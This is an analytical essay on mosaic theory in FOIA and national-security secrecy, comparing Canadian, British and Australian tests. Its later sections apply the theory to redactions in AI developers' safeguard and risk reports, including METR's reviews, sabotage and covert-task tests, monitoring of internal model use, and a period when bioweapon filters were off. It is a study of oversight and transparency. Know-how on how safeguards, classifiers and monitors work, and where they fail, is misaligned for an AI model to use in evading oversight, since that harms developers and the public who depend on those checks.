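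Limits on bulk access make it slow to compare many facilities. Suppose a reading room lets each visitor see ten chemical plants' analyses a month. One person would need a century to read 12,000 of them, and a hundred people would need a year. But a saboteur interested only in the 20 plants around one city could finish in two months, and one who has already chosen a plant needs a single visit. Visitors do at least lose the anonymity of an online search, which matters more to a saboteur than to a neighbour.

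EPA's proposed search by county is a much weaker limit. The United States has roughly 3,100 counties, so software that ran one search every ten seconds could search them all in under nine hours, unless the website blocked it. The restriction would be less of a nuisance to someone collecting the whole database than to a resident near a county line who doesn't know that the closest plant is on the other side. EPA argues that searching by county will help people discover nearby plants, but a map would do that better.

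An effective limit on how many records each person can see hinders researchers most, because they need the whole collection for the same reason an attacker would. Someone who wants to know whether plants with repeated accidents tend to be near schools cannot find out from ten plans a month. An agency could give approved researchers the full data under an agreement, as Homeland Security does for users of HIFLD Secure. That would help university teams more than local campaigners or journalists. A limit also works only while no complete copy is circulating, so it would protect the worst-case analyses better than the plans that outsiders have already copied.

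The public usually loses least when an agency withholds only the ranking, but how well this works depends on how hard the ranking is to reproduce. If an agency publishes the amount of chlorine at every plant, anyone can combine it with census figures and produce a crude list of the most dangerous sites in an afternoon. Gorman's analysis took years, so withholding his results could significantly delay anyone trying to reproduce them. The argument for protecting the Nth Country physicists' bibliography is similar, because the bibliography contained expert judgment about public documents.

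Keeping a ranking secret can also remove pressure to fix the worst sites. Some people argued in 2003 that publishing Gorman's critical targets would force government and industry to protect them. Michael Vatis, who had founded the government's infrastructure protection centre, saw a danger in the time between exposing a weakness and repairing it, though he doubted that obscurity was a winning strategy. Officials could give owners the ranking first and set a date for publishing it. The banks that saw Gorman's map began preparing without public disclosure, but a company with less to lose might do nothing until its neighbours found out about the risk.

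Flood maps are harder to divide this way. An agency could give each town a sheet showing only its own flood zone and when the water would arrive, and leave out the total number of people at risk. Anyone who collected the sheets could reassemble the map and estimate the total from census data. To withhold the total, the agency would have to deny some towns their sheets, and residents of those towns would lose the warning the map was meant to give them.

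## Can a mosaic claim be proved wrong?

Suppose a resident below a dam asks for her town's flood map, and the agency replies that someone could combine it with other towns' maps to plan an attack. To show that the agency is wrong, she would have to know which maps it has in mind, who might collect them and what those people would learn from them. If the agency won't tell her, she can only argue that her map looks harmless by itself, which doesn't contradict the agency's claim.

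To accept premise 5 of the mosaic argument, she has to trust the agency's judgment of the harm. Trusting a judgment you can't check yourself can be reasonable, as long as somebody else can check it. The main objection to mosaic theory is that nobody can check such a judgment, because no evidence would ever count against it.

### Pozen's objection

David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 2005, was the first detailed study of the theory. In his abstract, reprinted by Resource Connection (2005), Pozen, then a law student, called the theory "essentially valid". He objected that agencies applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, at odds with FOIA's text and purpose, and open to abuse. He wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely than precedent required.

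Mosaic claims conflict with FOIA's text mostly over the burden of proof. The act requires the agency to justify its refusal, so a requester should not have to refute anything. But once a judge accepts a general warning as plausible, the burden in practice shifts to the requester, who can win only by showing that no dangerous combination exists.

In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen warned that an agency may be drawn to a mosaic claim when it knows its case for secrecy is weak, because the claim is nearly impossible to rebut. Outsiders who haven't seen the records can't easily prove that an agency has this motive, but the incentive exists even if most officials are honest. Just Security reports that the government has used the theory more and more often since the 2001 attacks, which fits Pozen's suspicion but would also fit a real increase in danger.

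Pozen also remarked that "every case is, at heart, a 'mosaic' case", because people always combine new information with what they already know. Even a sailing order is useful only to a reader who knows where the ship is berthed and can decipher naval abbreviations. It still makes sense to call the order a direct hazard, since almost any hostile navy has that background, whereas few people have seen the tug company's bookings. But this is a difference of degree. Pozen concluded that judges should treat mosaic claims like other FOIA claims and not relax their standards when an agency uses the metaphor. By the same reasoning, a critic can't dismiss an agency's claim merely because it depends on other facts.

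### What would count as evidence against a claim

A naval officer could defend the secrecy of the leave calendar in either of these ways:

- "Someone could combine the calendar with other information and learn something damaging."
- "Someone who has the tug booking and the tide table could use the calendar to work out the day of sailing."

Anyone with the three papers can test the claim about the tug booking and the tide table. If the papers leave five possible days, the officer was wrong. That result doesn't disprove the general claim that a dangerous combination exists somewhere, because adding some other paper might still produce one. A failed search would disprove the general claim only if it had covered every combination.

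An agency making a general claim can also answer the objections a requester is most likely to raise. If she points out that a record is trivial, the agency can say that pieces of a mosaic always look trivial. If she shows that newspapers have printed the contents, it can say that official confirmation would add something. If an expert sees no danger, it can say that the expert may not know what adversaries have learned since the expert left government. If earlier releases did no visible harm, it can say that a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to reveal its success. Any of these answers may be true in a particular case, but if the agency can give all of them in every case, no outsider can disprove its claim.

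The Nation's *Letter From Newark* describes an extreme example from the lawsuits over people detained after September 2001. A man named Zeidan had worked in the ice-cream trade in Paterson, New Jersey, and it was hard to see what this had to do with national security. In the magazine's mocking paraphrase, the Justice Department replied that the lack of an obvious connection was the point, since terrorists might want to know which other Syrian ice-cream salesmen were under arrest. If Zeidan had been a chemist, the government could have cited his profession as an obvious reason for secrecy. If a suspicious job and an innocent one can both be used to justify secrecy, the job is not evidence that secrecy is needed.

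Pozen's charge is strongest against claims like this. It is weaker when the agency names the other facts, even if only to a judge, because the judge can then refute the claim even though the resident below the dam still can't. Much of the theory's apparent defect therefore comes from the procedure, which lets agencies win without saying anything specific enough to be proved wrong.

Even a specific claim is usually a forecast, and one outcome can't refute a forecast. If the navy releases the calendar and the ship sails safely, the release may still have been reckless. An experiment would give better evidence. The navy could give 20 analysts the public papers and also give ten of them the calendar. If eight of those ten name the right day and only three of the others do, the calendar matters. If both groups do about equally well, the officer has probably overestimated it, though groups this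 small could miss a modest effect. The analysts must not know the date beforehand, because a clue looks much more revealing to someone who already has the answer, which can mislead even an honest officer.

Such tests are possible. In the 2019 appeal over the FBI's files on mosaic theory, Judge Williams recalled that the bureau's director had described a test called "Operation Mosaic" in a 1982 article about seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA. No agency could run a test for every request, but one that expects to refuse hundreds of similar requests could run it once.

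### From description to argument

In *The Mosaic Theory*, the civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) accepts that insignificant information can become significant in combination, which he thinks is uncontroversial as a statement of fact. But he observes that people usually offer the theory "not as description but as argument", and the description supplies only premise 1.

The idea that small details add up can support opposite conclusions. In FOIA cases it has been a reason for courts to defer to the government, but in *United States v. Maynard* (2010) it gave the D.C. Circuit a reason to restrain the government. *Maynard* was the first major ruling to apply mosaic reasoning to the Fourth Amendment, and the reasoning helped a suspect whose car the police had tracked for weeks. As emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* points out, the court quoted the line from *Marchetti*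 about "a broad view of the scene."

Governments have also used the theory to keep people in prison. *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012) traces how the theory moved from intelligence analysis into the courts. It found the government invoking the state secrets privilege to withhold harmless facts on the grounds that they could form a mosaic. The government also used mosaics of weak evidence to defeat habeas petitions, in which detainees from the "war on terror" asked judges to rule on whether their imprisonment was lawful.

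Weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a detainee belonged to an armed group. According to three reports, he stayed at a certain guest house, travelled by a certain road and met a certain man, and each of these is twice as likely for a member as for anyone else. If the reports are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. But if one unreliable informer supplied all three, they may be worth little more than a single report, which would put the odds at about 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

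A judge in a detention case can look for this mistake because the government has to present the pieces of its mosaic and say what they are supposed to prove. That makes the mosaic easier to refute than one in a FOIA case, where the agency may withhold both the pieces and what they would reveal together. The government is also partly inconsistent when it tells one judge that courts can't assess a mosaic and asks another to rely on one. The inconsistency is only partial because a judge weighing evidence about a detainee doesn't have to guess what a foreign intelligence service already knows. Still, it suggests that judges can follow this kind of reasoning when someone explains it to them.

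### The case for trusting the agency

Suppose a counter-intelligence officer learns from an agent abroad that a hostile service has stolen the tug company's bookings, so she knows the leave calendar is the piece it lacks. She can't explain this in public without endangering the agent, and a newspaper's lawyer can't discover it independently. If the officer is right and a judge orders the release, the hostile service will keep the information even if an appeals court reverses the order, whereas a newspaper that is wrongly refused can ask again next month. The judge also hears unrelated cases, such as tax disputes, and may never have read an intelligence report.

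The method the officer has in mind is in real use. Shortly before WNYC Studios broadcast its interview with Pozen, American intelligence officials opened a centre to collect freely available information, including slogans on T-shirts in countries of interest. Other governments can do the same. In this example the officer is right about everything, and a rule that forced her to publish her reasoning would do serious harm.

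The officer's knowledge of the other pieces is the best reason to listen to her, but it also means she can list them for the judge. If she can't list them even in private, she is reporting a possibility rather than something she has seen. She may reply that long experience has given her a sense of danger she can't put into words. Such instincts are most reliable in jobs that provide quick feedback, like weather forecasting, but an official who withholds a record almost never finds out whether releasing it would have done harm. Agencies can also miss pieces that outsiders know well, as the researchers who sued ICE showed when they compared its redactions with its earlier releases.

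Explaining what the combined pieces would reveal is also dangerous. Howard Morland corrected some of his mistakes about the hydrogen bomb by studying the government's court papers. That danger justifies keeping the explanation from the public, but not from a judge who can read it in private. In a private review, though, nobody with a reason to challenge the officer's account would hear it. A court can reduce that problem by appointing an independent lawyer with a security clearance to question her.

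A judge should be more cautious because a release can't be undone, but only by a definite amount. Suppose losing the ship would be 10,000 times as bad as the public's loss from keeping the calendar secret. Secrecy is then justified if the release would raise the chance of losing the ship by more than 1 in 10,000. That threshold is very low, but an officer who can't say whether the risk is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million hasn't shown that the calendar meets it. Irreversible harm also supports delay much better than permanent secrecy, because the navy can release the calendar after the ship has sailed.

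A refusal can also be irreversible. The newspaper can ask for the calendar again, but nobody can attend a deportation hearing after it has ended. A voter who learns about official misconduct the day after an election can't change their vote.

Judges' lack of training is a reason to give them help. They regularly decide cases about medicine and engineering by listening to opposing experts. Pozen thought that courts "should be deferring but they shouldn't be abdicating". He especially criticized the Third Circuit for saying that it was unable to see the mosaic when it allowed the government to close deportation hearings. He asked why a court should be less able to see one than anybody else. Presumably the court had not seen the other pieces, but in that case it should have asked for them.

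Telling judges to defer less may not be enough. *Deference Conservation* (Brinkerhoff Listwa, 2018) argues that a command to decide cases afresh won't prevent deference from showing up elsewhere in a court's reasoning. It attributes the government's win rate of about 90 per cent in FOIA lawsuits to institutional concerns that will outlast any change in the standard of review. The law professor Margaret Kwoka found, in an article whose abstract Public Citizen published, that courts don't really decide FOIA cases afresh, yet cite their duty to do so when they allow agencies to raise claims in court. An agency that can change its reasons during a lawsuit is even harder to prove wrong.

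If Brinkerhoff Listwa is right, reformers would do better to change what the agency has to show. A deferential judge will accept a plausible answer to almost any question, but if the question is specific, somebody can at least compare the answer with the facts later.

### If any fact may be a piece

Pozen complained of the theory's "limitless character". Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, made a similar objection in an interview with Defense Media Network. He thought the theory was so ambiguous that officials could use it to justify withholding whatever they considered dangerous, and he was disturbed that a growing range of agencies relied on it. The objection runs as follows:

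1. Any fact could be a piece of some damaging picture.
2. An agency may withhold any fact that could be such a piece.
3. Therefore an agency may withhold any fact.

Even the agencies can't accept this conclusion, because FOIA obliges them to release records. Step 1 is hard to deny, so the mistake must be in step 2, which treats a mere possibility as a sufficient reason. The objection therefore defeats any mosaic claim that rests on possibility alone, but it doesn't show that every mosaic claim is bad.

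In the warship example, the submarine commander learns exactly as much from the tide table as from the leave calendar, so a navy that considered only possible combinations would have to ban tide tables. The navy allows them because boats would run aground without them and the harbour shops have already sold hundreds of copies. Once an official also considers what the public would lose and what the adversary already has, the mosaic argument no longer justifies withholding every fact.

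Other versions avoid the objection by limiting how many pieces the agency may withhold. If withholding one of the four papers is enough to protect the sailing date, the argument doesn't justify withholding the other three. But all four can still end up withheld if nobody chooses which one to keep secret, because different officials may each refuse to release theirs on the grounds that it is the one that matters.

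A claim can also look specific but justify withholding almost any record. An agency might say that a record would help to reveal "the direction of military research" or "how much investigators know". These are real secrets, but they are so broad that nearly every record in the relevant office has some bearing on them. A judge could test for this by asking the officer to name a record on the same subject that would be safe to release. If the officer can't think of one, the reasoning probably has no limit. The government would have failed this test when it closed every "special interest" deportation hearing.

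The claim that a complete list of detainees would show who was still free is easier to test. It applies only to a complete list, so it doesn't justify withholding an individual name.

### Tests in Canada, Britain and Australia

Canadian judges have said that a mosaic claim usually isn't enough by itself to justify withholding information. They rule under section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act, which deals with sensitive information in legal proceedings. A judge asks whether the information is relevant, then whether disclosure would injure national security, national defence or international relations. The Attorney General has to prove the injury with evidence, though the judge gives the government's assessment considerable weight and accepts it if it is reasonable. If disclosure would cause injury, the judge weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy.

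In *Khawaja* (2007), a man facing criminal charges wanted information that the government had removed from the evidence. Justice Mosley of the Federal Court accepted that an informed reader might fit an innocuous fact into a larger picture, but he said it is hard for a judge to take that reader's place. He held that the "mosaic effect" alone would not usually justify withholding a seemingly innocuous fact, and that the government had to explain further why that particular fact was dangerous.

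The Arar Commission case followed a few months later. Maher Arar had been tortured in a Syrian prison, and a commission of inquiry wanted to publish passages about what Canadian officials had done in his case. Justice Noël agreed with Mosley and added that alleging a mosaic effect is not enough, because the claim must have "some basis or reality" in the particular file. He authorised the release of some passages and kept others secret.

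In the Federal Court of Canada's *Khadr v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), Mosley considered the objection that the mosaic theory proves too much, and cited Pozen's article. He thought the mosaic concept had some logical appeal but would justify withholding all information, "no matter how innocuous", if carried to an extreme. Abdullah Khadr was fighting extradition to the United States and wanted documents to support his claim that he had been tortured in Pakistan. The government proved that disclosing most of the information would cause injury, chiefly because foreign agencies had supplied it in confidence. Mosley still found that the public interest favoured disclosure, so he ordered a summary that only the lawyers could see and use in the extradition case.

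Mosley treated one item differently. A newspaper had learned that Canadian officials knew of a $500,000 American bounty for Khadr's capture, and he let it publish this. The information was more than three years old, the American practice of paying bounties was public knowledge, no human source seemed to be at risk, and circumstances in Pakistan had changed. These are all reasons to think the fact would add little to a mosaic, and the government could have offered evidence against each.

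The Canadian rulings show that courts can demand evidence for a mosaic claim and still protect most of what the government wants to keep secret. The Attorney General can give this evidence in a closed hearing, which answers the objection that explaining the picture may reveal it. In Khadr's case, an independent lawyer, or *amicus*, helped the judge question the evidence. When Khawaja challenged the use of secret hearings, Justice Pelletier of the Federal Court of Appeal replied that banning them might produce more disclosure but not more meaningful disclosure, because the government would leave the sensitive details out of its evidence.

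The comparison with FOIA is limited because a judge has stronger reasons to press the government in these cases than when a newspaper requests records. Khawaja and Khadr were defending themselves in court, and Arar's case involved a public inquiry into torture.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reviews refusals under freedom of information law. ICO's *Section 24* describes a request to the House of Commons for information about its electronic devices. The ICO accepted that someone could combine the information with what was already public to make a disruptive cyber-attack more likely, and noted that hackers had attacked Parliament before. Those attacks are good evidence for premise 2, since they show that somebody wants to get in, but they don't show what further details would add to the figures on lost and stolen devices that the House already publishes. The ICO also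 weighed the public interest, which its guidance on the exemption treats as a separate question, and found that security was more important.

A dispute over MI5's carbon dioxide emissions shows the difficulty a requester faces. Information Rights and Wrongs, a blog about information law, introduced the case with the platitude that you don't know what you don't know. According to the blog, the requester asked MI5, the domestic security service, for its emissions under rules on environmental information. MI5 refused on national security grounds, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) upheld the refusal. She told the tribunal that MI5 had shown no causal link between disclosure and harm, and had given no evidence that harm was more likely than not.

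A jump in MI5's emissions from electricity might suggest a new computing centre, and a jump in emissions from flights might suggest more work abroad. But a single annual total combines these with emissions from heating, so a mild winter could hide a change in either. It therefore matters a great deal whether MI5 would release one total or a breakdown by source and site. A service that gives the same reason for refusing both hasn't shown that it considered the difference.

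Australian guidance focuses on how likely the harm is. *Part 5 Exemptions*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), covers exemptions for damage that "would or could reasonably be expected", including the national security exemption, and tells officials to assess how likely the predicted damage is. The OAIC's *FOI Guidelines Part 5 Exemptions* (2024) discusses mosaic theory under that exemption, so an official who relies on the theory still has to make this assessment. In a decision about a different exemption with the same wording, the OAIC quoted its guidelines as requiring more than "an assumption or allegation" that damage may occur.

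These instructions are sensible, but American classification rules already use nearly the same words, and judges have often accepted vague declarations as meeting them. The Canadian approach probably offers more protection because a judge asks for evidence about the particular file and someone other than the government can challenge that evidence.

### Five questions for a mosaic claim

An agency could answer the following questions publicly where that is safe, and privately before a judge where it isn't. Each question is about the premise with the same number, and each has a possible answer that would count against the claim.

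1. Which other facts would someone combine with this one, and what would they reveal together? The claim fails if a capable person who has all of them still can't reach the conclusion.
2. Who would collect these facts, and what shows that they have the access, skill and patience to do it? It isn't enough to say that adversaries exist.
3. What damage would follow, and on what date will the information stop being dangerous? The claim expires on that date unless the agency can justify a new one.
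4. What is the adversary's chance of success with this fact and without it? The claim fails if the adversary could easily get the same answer another way.
5. What would the public lose, and who outside the agency has compared that loss with the harm? The claim fails if the loss is greater, and it remains unproven if only the agency has made the comparison.

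## What AI safeguard reports withhold, and on what grounds

AI developers hold records that raise the same problem as the navy's leave calendar. A safeguard report describes a developer's protections against misuse of a model and the evidence that they work. Developers sometimes redact details that would let an outsider judge a protection, because the same details could help somebody get past it. Tax Analysts went to court under FOIA over the IRS's data cards, but the act covers only federal agencies, so a reader can't use it to challenge a private company's redactions.

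Most safeguard reports follow a similar outline. The developer names a threat, such as a person who asks the model for help with a biological weapon. It then describes its layers of protection, which may include training the model to refuse, running a classifier (a second program that reads messages and blocks dangerous ones) and having staff investigate suspicious accounts. It reports how well each layer held up when testers attacked it, and ends by judging the remaining risk.

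Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes this information in two places. It issues a system card with each new model, mainly to assess what the model can do. In February 2026 it also began publishing risk reports, which analyse a few catastrophic risks in more depth and which it expects to issue every three to six months. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and covers three threats: models that act against their developer's wishes, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the last is mainly about misuse, but developers redact material on all three, and outside reviewers have written more about the first two.

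A reader can learn something about Anthropic's defences from the table of contents alone. An appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models has headings for automated checks after the event, tests of those checks, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running it). It ends with a section headed "Important limitations", which an intruder would probably read first.

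Anthropic also used the August report to disclose a serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company then checked for harm. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's sorting, since staff read only 92 conversations.

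In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Publishing this in March 2026 would have been directly dangerous, but by August, when Anthropic described the weakness as past, the public could learn about it at much less risk.

### Redaction rules in California, New York and the European Union

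The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

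The requirement that a redaction be "necessary" is strict. If an attacker could learn the same thing from the developer's blog, removing it from the report wouldn't protect public safety. But the developer first decides what is necessary, and the redaction clause does not name anyone who may read the full text and disagree. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaking the law and could presumably ask to see the full text then.

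New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same as California's law on this point. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to another firm, Davis Polk, the Act has the same grounds for redaction as California's law, the same test of necessity, and the same five-year period for keeping the full text. The duty to explain a redaction is also qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases it as requiring the developer to describe the redaction's nature and justification "where possible".

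The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out material that would undermine their safety and security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. Developers send the fuller documents to the European Commission's AI Office, so a regulator can compare them with the public summaries, whereas California's redaction clause only requires the developer to keep the full text.

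These rules don't mention aggregation, compilation or a mosaic, but they also don't limit redaction to information that is hazardous by itself. A developer could cite "public safety" to redact a passage that would help an attacker by itself or only in combination with other documents, and could word the justification the same way in both cases.

California comes closest to the subject in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from information a model gives out if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. New York has the same exclusion. In effect, the test in both states is what the model adds to what people can already find. If a model gathered a hundred scattered facts into one set of instructions, someone would have to decide whether the scattered facts counted as a substantially similar form, which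 is close to Quist's question about compilations. But the test applies to the information a model gives its users, not to what a developer removes from a report.

Both American laws also require only summaries of the risk assessments, so a developer can leave out a detail without redacting anything, and then has no redaction to explain. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule might cover an omission that changed the meaning of a summary, but someone would have to know what the developer had left out.

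### What METR saw under the redactions

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has one section on publication and redactions and another on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Much of what the public knows about the company's redactions comes from one such reviewer, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

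In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions of a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative, and asked for public comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

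The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next, as well as the state of its internal research. Anthropic gave two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the removed passages. It explained that competitors would plausibly benefit from details of how Anthropic develops its models, but it did not describe how an attacker could use any of the passages.

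METR thought that publishing the withheld passages would do little for transparency or safety, or would even do harm, with one partial exception. Anthropic had privately given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Claude Opus 4, and METR relied on it in judging what the model could do. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared this estimate, without giving the figure, so readers at least knew that METR's agreement was based partly on a number they couldn't see.

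Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Footnotes gave intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety as the reason for the fifth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputed two of these labels. METR said that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security", which suggests that the redaction was partly meant to protect Anthropic's own defences. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside.

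METR found that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Premise 5 of the mosaic argument requires this kind of comparison, and here an organization outside the company made it. Premise 4 requires comparing an attacker's chance of success with and without the passage. METR did not report that comparison, and had no reason to for the four commercial redactions.

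These explanations rarely mention attackers, possibly because of the reports' subject. A report on whether a model might sabotage its developer contains fewer secrets useful to an attacker than a report on weapons filters. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report also deal with misalignment and automated research, not weapons.

Less detail is available about other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without permission. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions. This assurance is useful to readers who trust METR, but it doesn't reveal what the companies removed or why.

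Lucas Sato, a METR employee, said that METR's public report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some material after a pre-publication review, including details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought such a review reasonable for a public report that was not meant as robust formal oversight.

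### When the best evidence is missing

By November 2026 the redactions were much larger. METR had used extensive access to internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

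METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A naval officer who can't explain why the leave calendar matters has the same problem, but here the secret would be most useful to a rival company.

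The missing evidence matters more than it did in the sabotage reports because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they could see only METR's conclusions.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic why the information was redacted. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company continued to assess.

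The risk of showing the evidence to a parliamentary committee would come mainly from leaks, since the committee is not a competitor. American judges regularly read disputed government records in private despite the same risk. Anthropic may have had a safety reason as well as a commercial one for the redactions. Its chief executive had publicly called on AI companies to slow down, and a company that fears faster progress has some reason not to help its rivals speed up. But White mentioned that call separately and did not use it to justify the redactions.

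California's redaction clause would probably not have helped the committee even if it applied in Britain, because it covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the state's law. METR wrote and published this assessment itself.

### Omissions that leave no mark

A reader who counts five redactions in a report still can't tell how many other facts its writers left out. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers did not appear in the company's report. METR learned, for example, that an automated scan of the training tasks for worrying incentives had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that there were flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention.

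These facts are not obviously dangerous to publish, and METR published them in its review. The flaws in the test probably meant that the model was worse at hiding its actions than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reassured METR about the model, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information it shared privately, so its approval of the five redactions does not cover these omissions.

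A change of wording can also alter what readers understand. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

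The missing caveat seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, or even a competitor who had already read "not yet by a factor of 2", but it would have shown the public how close Anthropic thought it might be to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

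### Who checks the reviewers' access

Outside reviewers can publish such discrepancies only if their agreement with the developer lets them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or stopped its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and after its feedback METR made only small changes that did not affect the conclusions. Readers still had to rely on Anthropic choosing not to use these powers. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and expected later reviews to have different terms.

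*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular independent audits as a remedy. It accepts that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. An auditor would therefore see the private material and publish a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full one.

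The reliability of such a summary would depend on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues consider this the best the industry had achieved by January 2026. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at that level. A reviewer may therefore be right that the redactions they were shown don't matter, but not know that the developer withheld something else.

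### A reason that developers have not given

The recorded reasons for redacting AI safeguard reports are trade secrets, intellectual property, commercial sensitivity, misuse, public safety, and operational or national security. No developer, regulator or government institute appears to have said explicitly that it redacts these reports because harmless passages could become dangerous in combination. Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is the closest to that argument, since a rival would combine the redacted details with its own research. But Anthropic has not said that those details are harmless alone, and the harm it describes is that competitors would catch up or move faster.

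A redaction labelled "misuse" or "public safety" could rest on a mosaic argument. A developer may remove a sentence about one classifier because of what an attacker could learn by reading it alongside last year's system card, or because it thinks the sentence is dangerous by itself. Readers can't tell which from a two-word footnote. Someone could therefore defend these redactions with a mosaic argument, but they would have to specify the other facts involved.

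## Does aggregation risk justify redacting a safeguard report?

A developer that uses the mosaic argument to defend its redactions has to justify them passage by passage, because a safeguard report mixes different kinds of information. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the fact that a classifier reads users' messages, but might be able to defeat the classifier with a description of a request it fails to recognise. Other facts, such as how long the developer takes to repair a fault, are useful only in combination with other information.

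### When secrecy helps the defender

Computer security specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001), a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to explain how both could be right. He gave the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next one will walk round it, and so will anyone who hears about it. Hiding a defence therefore works best against a first attack and badly when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, as they usually can with computers.

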